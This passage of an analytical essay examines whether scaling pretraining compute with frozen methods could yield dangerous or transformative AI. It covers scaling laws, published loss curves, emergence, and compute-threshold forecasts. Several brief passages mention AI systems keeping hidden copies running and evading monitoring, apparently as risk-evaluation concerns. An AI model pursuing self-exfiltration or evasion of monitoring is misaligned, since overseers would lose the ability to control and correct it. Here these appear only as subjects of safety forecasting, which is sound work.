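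This doesn't make the outlook better overall, because the improvement is faster but there is less left to improve. Under the corrected formula, going from 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP lowers the total loss by 7%, and going from 10^26 to 10^27 lowers it by 1%. Ord similarly notes that the curve for the 2022 results bends away from a straight line on logarithmic axes, so returns diminish even faster than under a power law.

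Recent data from OpenAI have strengthened the optimists' case. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, cited the company's published losses as support for the title's claim. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Pretraining can clearly still improve. But the graph plots loss against release date instead of compute, and OpenAI kept changing its methods over those four years. The acceleration could have come from larger runs, better methods or both, and only the gains from larger runs would continue under a software freeze.

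If the thought experiment lets hardware grow without limit, steeply diminishing returns only delay the result. They become an objection when someone has to supply the chips, electricity and text.

### How far the curve can be trusted

Extending the curve by a few orders of magnitude can work well with the right formula. *Meta Models* (2026) tested several forecasts on Delphi, a set of 88 training runs by Held and the Marin Community that share one recipe. Forecasters could use the 81 runs of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP to predict the seven larger ones, the largest of which used 10^23 FLOP, 333 times as much. The Delphi team's own forecast missed by 0.018 nats on average. A Chinchilla-type formula fitted to the same small runs missed by 0.149 nats. That is almost as large as the entire reducible loss of 0.157 nats that the corrected 2024 formula gives for Chinchilla, though the two projects used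 different test texts.

The most accurate method in the test added a learned correction to the Chinchilla formula. Its error averaged 0.009 nats but rose from about 0.006 at 10^22 FLOP to 0.032 at 10^23. A factor of 333 is about two and a half orders of magnitude, while the last row of the table covers twelve.

Part of the trouble may be that the Chinchilla formula treats size and data as independent, so that the benefit of a larger model is the same however much text it reads. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the separate effects would suggest. They added one exponent, k, to allow for this:

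L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla formula, but the best fit to the paper's own 134 runs had k = 0.31. Fitting k instead of fixing it at 1 cut the average error on three much larger test runs from 5.2% to 0.7%. On Farseer, a set of 404 runs by another team, it only cut the error on the most distant runs from 2.5% to 2.3%. The Chinchilla formula had fit both sets very closely inside the measured range, so a close fit there is weak evidence that a formula extrapolates well.

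The extra exponent k also slows the predicted progress, because it multiplies the combined exponent from the earlier derivation. After compute grows by twelve orders of magnitude, about 6% of the reducible loss remains on the fit to the paper's own runs and 14% on the Farseer fit. The reducible loss is also larger in these fits than in the Chinchilla formula, because the irreducible loss is lower.

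When Videau and colleagues changed the formula fitted to the Farseer runs, the estimated irreducible loss fell from 0.45 to 0.03 nats. They do not take this to mean that a perfect model could predict almost everything. None of the runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so the data are consistent with either a fixed floor or a part that declines very slowly. The study of program code has the same problem. Its Chinchilla-type formula gives an irreducible loss of 0.22, whereas a more complicated formula that fits slightly better gives zero. The irreducible loss, E, therefore depends on the choice of formula and is not a measured limit on what transformers can learn.

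The exponent may not be constant either. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* reported noticeably different slopes for the smallest, middle and largest models. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found an exponent of about 0.115 at small scale and 0.032 at large scale, and suggests that the commonly reported value of about 0.05 may average over two phases. An exponent of 0.032 would leave 41% of the reducible loss after a trillionfold increase in compute, while other formulas give lower figures, some under 1%. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises treating a scaling law as a local description of the data, which seems right for a range this wide.

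All of these laws also assume that the kind of text doesn't change. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* points out that clear laws exist only for how loss on text from one fixed source depends on model size and the amount of training text from that source. They do not cover a change of data or reinforcement learning. Hoffmann and colleagues trained on less than one full pass through their text, so their formula describes the value of fresh tokens. At 10^38 FLOP, twelve orders of magnitude above 10^26, the corrected formula would call for about 10^19 fresh tokens. A developer who had to repeat old text instead could not count on loss following the same curve.

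Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would not be enough to predict what the model could do. The loss is an average over many tokens, and most of them have nothing to do with any given skill. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher and did better in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, but it did worse in formal logic and in college mathematics, where it scored 32% to Gopher's 37%.

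## Does better text prediction bring dangerous abilities?

Models with lower loss are usually more capable, but nobody can say in advance how much more capable, or at which tasks. Forecasters can use scaling laws to predict loss from compute. To infer ability from loss, they have mostly relied on an argument about what good prediction requires and, since November 2026, also on figures that OpenAI and Anthropic have published about their own models.

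### What a very good predictor would have to know

The writer Gwern Branwen made the argument at length in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). A network that learns to predict text picks up the easiest patterns first, such as which letters are common, and then words and grammar. After that, it can lower its loss only by correctly predicting words that depend on facts, on what a character in a story knows, or on whether a step in an argument follows. These words are rare, so learning to predict them barely changes the average loss, but most of what we would call understanding shows up in predicting them.

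A model can get much better at a rare kind of reasoning while its average loss barely changes. Suppose one token in 10,000 requires such reasoning to predict, and the probability a model gives the right token in those cases rises from 1% to 90%. The loss on each of those tokens falls by ln(0.90/0.01), or 4.5 nats, but the average loss over all tokens falls by only 0.00045 nats. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP still has 0.063 nats of reducible loss, enough for about 140 improvements of this size. The roughly 3% of loss that scaling could still remove might therefore bring trivial or enormous gains in ability, depending on which predictions improve.

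Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, discussed how prediction relates to comprehension in an interview with Clearer Thinking (2022). In 2023 he gave what became the standard example, in which a detective is about to name the murderer at the end of a long novel. To predict that name well, a reader has to have followed the plot and weighed the clues.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, took the argument further in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He argued that training a model to predict human text doesn't limit it to human-level ability, because predicting text can take more ability than writing it. A predictor has to work out what each of millions of different authors will write next. Some text also contains things that its author never worked out by thinking. The results section of a scientific paper reports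 what happened in the laboratory, so predicting it well means predicting the experiment. Another example is a list of hashes (scrambled codes that are easy to compute from a piece of text and practically impossible to reverse), each followed by the text it came from. The author started with the text and could easily compute the hashes, but a perfect predictor would have to reverse them.

In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even a small version of GPT-3, a model from 2020. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that predicting text is a different task from writing it. It also weakens any quick inference from better prediction to dangerous abilities, because a model that was already better than humans at its training task was still useless at most human jobs.

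The opposing view is that a model trained on human text will stay near human level. A perfect predictor that receives the first half of a mediocre essay will predict that the second half is most likely mediocre too. Text sampled from its predictions will be just like human writing, mistakes included, even if making those predictions took superhuman calculation.

Sutskever suggested in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that we could ask the model what a person with great insight and wisdom would do. Perhaps no such person exists, but a good enough network might extrapolate from the people who do. He may be right, but pretraining doesn't test this, because it penalises bad predictions of real text and there is no real text by the imaginary person to compare with the model's guess.

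A chess experiment gives some idea of how far pure imitation can go. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained transformers on the games of weak players, rated at most 1,000, and the models played at about 1,500. They reached this level when they were made to play their most probable moves instead of sampling from the whole range. Weak players make different mistakes, so the move that most of them favour is often better than the one any single player would make. But a model trained on the games of players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them in the same way. Pooling people's choices removes errors they don't share, but it can't be expected to supply a move that none of them would consider.

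Still, pooling could matter greatly for misuse. A system that combined what all specialists have written, with fewer of their individual errors, would come close to replacing the scarce experts that Anthropic's higher threshold for biological weapons is about, without thinking of anything new. Yudkowsky's stronger conclusion matters more for AIs acting alone against human opposition, but a task without a ceiling can still have parts that no affordable transformer will ever learn. Nobody expects larger models to reverse hashes, for example, so in practice text containing them adds to the irreducible loss. The argument from prediction leaves open how much of experimental science is like the hash and how much is like the detective novel.

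### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) argued that ability often doesn't rise smoothly as the loss falls. If so, developers may not see danger approaching. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. In one of its many examples, GPT-3's scores on arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

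Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came mostly from the scoring. Suppose a test gives credit for a ten-token answer only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it scores p^10.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
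|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The first column can rise steadily with scale while the second stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with partial credit, the scores improved smoothly with scale. They also found that more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit.

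*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) plotted test scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. Models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well. On some tests, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, then began to rise. This happened even with a smoother scoring method, so some thresholds seem to be real.

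The mirage argument is also less reassuring about danger than about exams, because real tasks are often all-or-nothing, like the scoring in the second column. An attempt to build a weapon, or to keep hidden copies of an AI running, can fail if one step out of many goes wrong. Over a fairly short stretch of scaling, slow improvement in each step can then turn a hopeless plan into one that is likely to succeed. Schaeffer and colleagues' result is useful in practice because a developer who measured the separate steps would get some warning, but the developer would have to know which steps to measure. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky responding to OpenAI's published losses that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale.

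### The losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses on 22 November 2026, as a first step towards making loss a shared measure for safety standards. GPT-4o's loss on the chart is about 0.904 nats per token, so the model gave the true next token of OpenAI's code a probability of around 40% (as a geometric mean).

Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, a model almost three years older, and concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was larger. Pretraining started to improve again with GPT-5.3. Loss had fallen sharply by GPT-6.2, and it fell sharply again in a model that OpenAI has not released.

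Cotra and Denain at METR fitted two straight lines to the chart, joined at a break in February 2026, and left out the unreleased model. Loss falls by 0.156 a year on the second line and 0.022 on the first, so the second is 7.1 times as steep. The ratio depends on the fitting method, and METR gives a range of about four to ten, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). For comparison, GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 below GPT-4o's, a drop that would take 15 months at the old rate and about two months at the new one.

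The simplest explanation is better methods. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, and OpenAI may have found several improvements at about the same time. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests more specifically that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept improving the methods and its stock of chips kept growing. Once the company solved its pretraining problems, it could apply two years of research at once and run several larger training runs in quick succession. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months after Spud, which left time for another big training run, since outside observers think one takes three or four months. gw doesn't claim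 to know that this happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out of the analysis.

Anthropic's curve gives gw's story some support. When Kaplan published it on 4 December, METR added that Anthropic's loss also seemed to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. We would expect this if the flat stretch was a problem specific to OpenAI. The two companies measured loss on different text, so only the slopes are comparable.

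A software freeze would keep one cause in gw's explanation, the larger runs on waiting chips, but remove the other, the two years of accumulated research. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. That graph would do more to separate the two causes than any further analysis of this one.

Ord, who considers the returns to scaling poor, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admitted it had little held-out text to test on. A small sample matters less when every model is tested on the same text, because an unusually hard passage worsens all their scores together. It could still favour some models, for example if the code is in a style that only the recent ones have learned well.

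Part of the flat stretch may also come from a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o. It has a larger vocabulary, so its tokens tend to be longer and harder to predict. If OpenAI reported loss per token without correcting for this, GPT-4o and its successors look worse relative to GPT-4 than they should. This would not explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

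Ord's more serious objection is that recent models train more heavily on code, so a test on code would exaggerate how much their prediction has improved overall. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of models with downloadable weights on three mixtures of web pages, code and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended. The three losses moved closely together, and the choice of mixture made little difference to the study's main result. This makes Ord's explanation less likely for models in general, but does not rule it out for OpenAI's models, which were not in the study.

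### Ability did not speed up at the same time

If loss measured ability directly, a sevenfold acceleration would be easy to see in test results. But according to Techkoll, METR finds no break at the corresponding time in either its own index or Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

Epoch's index did speed up earlier, around April 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* connects this with the rise of reasoning models and the growing focus on reinforcement learning (RL). *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, breaks the index down by company and finds that each sped up once. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale RL for reasoning may have caused both increases, and that Anthropic adopted it later.

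OpenAI's ability index and its loss thus began improving faster about two years apart. In 2024 the index rose faster while the loss hardly moved, and in 2026 the loss fell much faster while the index kept rising at the same rate. The 2026 result counts more against the view that a bigger predictor would be much more dangerous.

On 5 December Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich proposed an explanation in a METR research note, a format METR reviews less than its reports. Their hypothesis is that models also differ in how much they gain from using many output tokens to reason before they answer. Progress in this could raise benchmark scores even when the base model's loss barely changes. OpenAI's models have relied on the two factors in different proportions over time, and scores on both indices reflect the combination because models can use output tokens flexibly.

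This explanation is plausible, but the index would follow a straight line only if gains from longer reasoning slowed at about the time that gains from pretraining sped up, which would be something of a coincidence. Alternatively, many of the tests may have become too easy for the best models, so the index understates recent progress. METR said in November that capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

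### GPT-4.5 against o3

Kaplan's reply to Pachocki contains the most useful comparison so far, between OpenAI's published losses and scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score | Gain over GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 15.5 |
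| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 22 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 10 |

The equal losses suggest that o1 and o3 started from much the same base model as GPT-4o. OpenAI then trained them by reinforcement learning (RL) to reason before answering. For GPT-4.5, it instead put the extra effort into pretraining a larger model. Comparing the four models is close to a natural experiment, and on this index RL raised the score more than twice as much as pretraining a larger model did. Anthropic's models show a smaller version of the effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

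Ivanov cites Epoch's estimate that the frontier on its public index rises by 16.6 points a year. If Anthropic's scale is roughly similar, the gain from the larger pretraining run equals about seven months of progress, and the gain from GPT-4o to o3 about sixteen. But the reference page *Epoch AI* explains that scores on the two indexes are not directly comparable, because Anthropic adapted Epoch's method for internal use with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own, and few results link the two sets of tests.

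The choice of tests probably favors o1 and o3. RL works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and benchmark designers also like questions with checkable answers. A larger base model tends to bring other gains, especially in factual recall. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it reported that the model answered 62.5% of a set of short factual questions correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o and 47% for o1. Giving knowledge more weight in the index would have narrowed the gap or perhaps reversed it. Broad knowledge is also part of what someone without expertise lacks when trying to misuse a model.

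The comparison has other confounds. The reasoning models wrote far more tokens per question, so some of their gain came from extra inference compute. GPT-4.5 came out nine months after GPT-4o and probably benefited from better data and post-training as well as size, so even its 10 points may overstate the effect of scale. GPT-4.5 is also only one model, and because a developer can botch a large training run, one disappointing run is weak evidence about the next.

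The comparison also lacks the model that matters most for the freeze, one with GPT-4.5's pretraining and o3's reinforcement learning (RL). Methods frozen in December 2026 already include RL, so the freeze would keep the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 but rule out another such invention. More hardware could still provide a better base model for the same RL. If the gains from pretraining and RL add up, that model would score about 159. It would score higher if RL works better on a stronger base, and lower if the two gains partly overlap. GPT-5.5, a later reasoning model, has a loss close to GPT-4.5's, but too many other things had changed by then for it to stand in for the missing model.

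### Loss as a lower bound

Kaplan calls loss a lower bound on capability. A model can't predict difficult text well without having learned a good deal about it, so a low loss is evidence of at least a certain level of ability. But RL can add a great deal of ability that the loss doesn't reflect, so a high or unchanged loss isn't evidence that ability is limited. In a footnote, Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives some real text a probability of zero, but it could still be arbitrarily capable at everything else.

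The strength of the bound depends on the test text. A low loss on one company's code shows that a model has learned that sort of code, but is much weaker evidence about its grasp of chemistry or its ability to persuade people. Loss therefore puts only a weak bound on dangerous abilities, and two models with equal losses could be on opposite sides of a safety threshold. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model its knowledge, post-training gives it access to that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it. On this account, a better predictor has more dangerous knowledge, and the later stages determine how much of it anyone can use.

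RL also changes the old argument about imitation, because it rewards answers that work, whether or not a person would have given them. In December 2026, Techkoll reported OpenAI's announcement that one of its models had disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, a famous open problem in topology. No author of the model's training text could have supplied that answer. A result of this kind would mean that today's methods as a whole can go beyond the people they learned from, at least in a field where a proof can settle the question, but it wouldn't show how much a bigger predictor contributed.

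Kaplan concludes that if developers agreed to cap pretraining loss, they would put more of their effort into RL, which could be more dangerous. They could also alter the measured loss by changing how they train or how they format the test. According to oaoage, Anthropic prefers to track a combination of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is close to RAND's requirement that a hostile AI hide what it is doing, and a model's loss on held-out code is poor evidence of that ability.

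Ivanov's study estimates how much ability can rise while loss stays the same. It covers 19 reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicts each model's score on Epoch's index from its release date and its base model's loss. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The frontier for such models rose by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of the progress could have happened without any improvement in prediction. Ivanov is unsure whether this carries over to the leading companies' closed models, and some of the gain may come from distilling those models.

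A software freeze would remove most of those 6.9 points, except any that could still come from longer reinforcement learning and from running models for longer. It would also remove part of the remaining 6.4, because better data and training methods have also lowered the loss, and the study can't separate their effect from that of bigger computers.

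## How much compute would be enough without new ideas?

Nobody can yet predict which abilities a lower loss would bring, so some forecasters instead estimate how much compute a training run would need to produce a transformative AI with only the methods of the day. Cotra's 2020 estimate centred on about 10^35 FLOP. Kokotajlo replied in 2021 that 10^35 would very probably be more than enough. In 2023 a researcher at Epoch AI put the figure at about 10^32 with that year's methods. The largest training runs of 2025 used somewhat more than 10^26.

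None of these figures is an estimate of the compute needed for an extinction-level AI. In the AXRP interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra said she counted software as transformative if it made the world economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Nobody had built a transformative AI to measure, so Cotra's report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), uses six comparisons from biology, which she calls anchors. Each gives a range for the compute researchers would need to build such an AI if they had 2020's architectures and algorithms and a few years to work with them.

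Three of the anchors start from the size of the human brain. Cotra took the brain to do the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second and guessed that a transformative model would need ten times as many. If the model had a similar ratio of computation to parameters as existing networks, it would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. She then estimated how much experience such a network would need:

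training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs in one second of running at human speed, and P is its number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of training examples, with K around 1,700 and α around 0.8. H is the effective horizon length, which is how many seconds the model has to run before its trainers can tell whether one version did better than another. This is about a second for predicting the next word, but it could be years for running a company.

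With a horizon of nine hours, the central values give 10^16 × (3.2 × 10^4) × 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8, or about 2 × 10^35 FLOP. Cotra combined the whole ranges instead and got a median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP for this case.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain does by age 32, with an allowance for less efficient learning | 10^28 | 5% |
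| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of about half a minute | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like computation, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of about nine hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all animal nervous systems have ever done | 10^41 | 10% |
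| None of these | More than the evolution anchor allows | | 10% |

The horizon was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. She thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Evolution may have needed generations to select for this ability, since the benefits of learning well appear over months or years. But trainers might avoid long horizons by having models imitate experts, by rewarding each step as it happens, or by building long chains of reasoning out of short ones. Skills learned over short horizons might also carry over to longer ones.

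The remaining anchors use cruder arithmetic. A brain that does 10^15 operations a second has done 10^24 after a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Cotra multiplied this by about a thousand because machine learning needs much more experience than people do (GPT-3 had read about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text). She then lowered the probability that a very small training run would be enough, since a company could already have made a fortune from one, which raised the median to 10^28. For evolution, she assumed that about 10^21 creatures with the nervous system of a small worm were alive at any time, each doing 10^4 operations a second. Over 10^16 seconds, they would have done 10^41 operations.

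Cotra's overall median was near 10^35 because of the weights in the table. The three lowest-compute anchors have 35% of the probability between them, so the halfway point falls in the middle of the medium-horizon anchor. She gave the exact median only as a curve on a chart, which Kokotajlo measured with a ruler to get about 10^35.

Cotra also put 90% probability on an evolution-sized training run, or a smaller one, being enough with the methods of 2020. One of her reasons was that AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. She estimated that our ancestors' nervous systems together performed more computation than that every second. If training were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been only about as capable as the earliest jellyfish.

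This 90% does not apply to a frozen recipe. The genome anchor, read literally, needs a new kind of architecture, and the evolution anchor could mean simulating natural selection. For the long horizon, Cotra imagined populations of agents that compete and cooperate in rich simulated worlds for years of their own time. The short horizon is the closest to simply making a language model bigger. A transformer with 3 × 10^14 parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter as in the Chinchilla results, would take 6 × (3 × 10^14) × (6 × 10^15), or 1.1 × 10^31 FLOP, almost exactly Cotra's figure for that anchor. The agreement is partly luck, because the Chinchilla results came out in 2022 and imply more data than Cotra's rule at this size. According to a comment on her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), the original report had not treated the quantity of data as a separate factor.

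Looking back at the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander thinks events have ruled out a horizon of seconds, because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without having become transformative. He seems to confuse the length of a task with the length of the training experience. Also, no training run has come anywhere near the short-horizon anchor's median of 10^31 FLOP. Models pretrained with feedback on every token can now do long programming tasks, which suggests that short-horizon skills carry over to longer tasks. But reinforcement learning on longer tasks has helped too, so this ability can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

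Alexander makes a better point, which is that the stranger anchors matter little. The high and low ones roughly cancel out, and a forecast based only on a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days would have been almost the same. The forecast was badly wrong about how fast software would improve, but a freeze sets that rate to zero anyway.

### A trillion times more compute

Kokotajlo agreed with most of Cotra's framework but thought she put too much probability on needing more than 10^35 FLOP. To convey this intuition, *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* describes a world in which a fairy makes every computer a trillion times faster in 2016, giving DeepMind 10^35 FLOP for a project that actually used 10^23. Kokotajlo asks what people would build in the next five years and how likely it is that some of it would be transformative, and he suggests five projects they might build.

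**OmegaStar** is a much larger AlphaStar. The original had about 10^8 parameters, a tenth of the number of synapses in a honeybee. OmegaStar has ten million times as many, which makes it about the size of a human brain. It trains on each of the 30,000 games in the online store Steam for as long as AlphaStar trained on StarCraft. This takes about a tenth of the compute budget. The developers can use the rest to train it to predict text, images and video, and to let billions of people talk to it.

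**Amp(GPT-7)** starts with a transformer of 10^17 parameters, trained on 10^17 pieces of text, audio and video using 6 × 10^34 FLOP. Users then write a library of small functions for it, such as breaking a question into parts, searching the web or judging which of several plans looks best. Larger programs call these functions, and the model learns to write new ones. Finally, the developers run 50,000 such programs for 100 million calls each, keep and vary the best, and repeat this for 50,000 generations. Apart from this evolutionary search, the design closely resembles today's AI agents. Kokotajlo estimated that the search would take about 1.5 × 10^35 FLOP, counting six operations per parameter for each token and one token per call. A commenter pointed out that running a model takes only two operations per parameter for each token, and that a call uses many tokens. If a call takes 100 tokens,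 the search needs over 30 times as much compute as Kokotajlo estimated, though running fewer generations would bring it back within the compute budget.

**Crystal Nights**, named after a short story, would rerun evolution in a virtual world. Cotra estimated that evolution took 10^41 FLOP, so the project would have to be a million times more efficient than nature. Kokotajlo suggests starting with land animals that already have large brains, making large brains need little food, and breeding directly for intelligence. Scattered monoliths could give food to any creature that solves a puzzle.

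**Skunkworks** uses the compute for engineering. NASA had already flown antennas designed by an evolutionary search program, and a pair of them reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for a contractor's pair. Kokotajlo imagined simulations a million times more detailed, with 1,000 variants of each design improved over 1,000 generations. He was unsure that this would be transformative, but thought it could make it much easier for small states and other groups to build weapons of mass destruction, which is the only route to misuse he spelled out for any of the five.

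**Neuromorph** simulates a brain neuron by neuron. The developers scan a brain as well as they can, fill in the gaps at random, and see whether the simulation learns anything. A standard neuron model takes about 1.2 million operations per second, so a whole brain takes about 10^17 operations per second, and simulating it for a year takes less than 10^25 operations. The budget covers 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains.

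Kokotajlo put the chance that at least one of these projects would be transformative at 90%. He would have said 99% based on his own reasoning alone, but he allowed for unknowns and other people's judgement. Cotra's median implied about 50%, and Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a report on power-seeking AI, thought 65%. In Cotra's model, raising this probability from 50% to 80% brought the median date for transformative AI forward by about ten years, from just after 2050 to around 2040.

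Only the first stage of Amp(GPT-7), training a much larger transformer in the usual way, fits a strict software freeze. OmegaStar, Crystal Nights and Neuromorph would each need a new method, and Skunkworks isn't mainly about training an AI.

Kokotajlo's expectations for that transformer relied on a 2020 scaling law that has no irreducible loss. In line with that law, he expected GPT-7 to have about a quarter of GPT-3's loss. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a loss of 2.01 nats for a model with GPT-3's size and training data, and 1.82 of those are irreducible, so no amount of compute could lower the loss by more than about 10%. That reduction might still bring enormous gains in ability, but the forecast of a fourfold drop is no longer a reason to expect them.

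### Large numbers and missing outcomes

A later review posted under the essay complained that the projects describe inputs and leave readers to imagine the outcomes. The reviewer noted that GPT-3's actual training budget would already have been enough to run a small version of the breeding stage in Amp(GPT-7), with 10,000 calls per run and about 1,600 programs over 1,600 generations, but nobody had done so. No one knows how the number of generations relates to what the programs can do, so if 1,600 generations sounds like too few, it is hard to say why 50,000 would be enough.

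Kokotajlo largely accepted this. He said he meant the essay to bring the disagreement into the open and had left out much of the argument, partly for lack of time and partly because he was uneasy about publishing designs for powerful AI. He would have argued from trends, for example that because AlphaStar played StarCraft extremely well with a tiny network, a brain-sized one should play every game extremely well. That is reasonable for games, but it doesn't show that the ability would carry over to science or business, which the case for transformative AI requires.

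The researcher Rohin Shah tested Neuromorph by estimating what the same approach would cost for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Running 100 generations of 100 simulated worms for a day each would take about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, or roughly $3 of computing at the time, yet as far as Shah knew, nobody had produced anything as impressive as a worm this way. Kokotajlo replied that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron, because their genes can specify each neuron individually. Shah answered that a hundredfold difference would raise the price only to $300. Kokotajlo already thought Neuromorph the least likely of the five to succeed, though he still gave it better than even odds.

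*Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"*, by Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret, was more favorable to the projects. All three reviewers found them worrying but wanted more of the reasoning spelled out. For example, they asked why the model should be GPT-7 and not GPT-8 or GPT-9. They saw reason to expect great improvement on tasks where GPT-3 had already made a breakthrough, but not on tasks where it had made little progress.

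The reviewers' main complaint was that the essay never defends the claim that anyone could get a trillion times more compute soon. Getting that much would take several hardware breakthroughs, which fits poorly with an argument that no new ideas are needed. Kokotajlo replied that he had not assumed this. Cotra's framework separates how much compute would be enough from when people will have it, and the essay addresses only the first question. He is right that his argument doesn't need the assumption. The reviewers' point matters more for predicting a date than for whether more hardware could be enough in principle.

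Kokotajlo considered it trivial that some amount of compute would be enough in principle, and thought the only real disagreement was over how much. His reasons were that mathematicians have proved that a large enough neural network can approximate practically any function, and that with unlimited compute we could also search through every possible architecture. But if the software is frozen, it is less certain that any amount would be enough. The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training on a given body of text would find them, and searching for a better architecture would end the freeze.

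### Passing for human

Epoch AI tried to estimate the compute needed from scaling laws, without comparisons to the brain. Its "direct approach", by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu (2023), starts from the idea that if nobody can tell a model's work from an expert's, the model must be at least as competent as the expert. They had in mind the task of writing scientific papers, because cheap automated science would probably transform the economy.

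The reducible loss has a second meaning that makes the calculation possible. If the irreducible loss is the true unpredictability of human text, the reducible loss is the average amount of evidence that each token gives a perfect judge about whether a human or the model wrote the text. A model with a low reducible loss gives itself away slowly. People are worse judges than this ideal, so Epoch multiplies the number of tokens by a slowdown factor, s:

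tokens needed to tell them apart ≈ s × ln(odds the judge requires) / reducible loss

A judge who wants odds of 20 to 1 needs 3 nats of evidence. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP has a reducible loss of 0.063 nats per token, so a perfect judge would need about 48 tokens. Epoch's central guess was that a human judge would need 53 times as many, or about 2,500. We can also use the formula to estimate the compute a model would need to pass over a longer text.

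| Length over which the model must pass | Compute, corrected 2024 constants (FLOP) | Compute, original 2022 constants (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 3 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 |
| 5,600 tokens | 9 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^29 |
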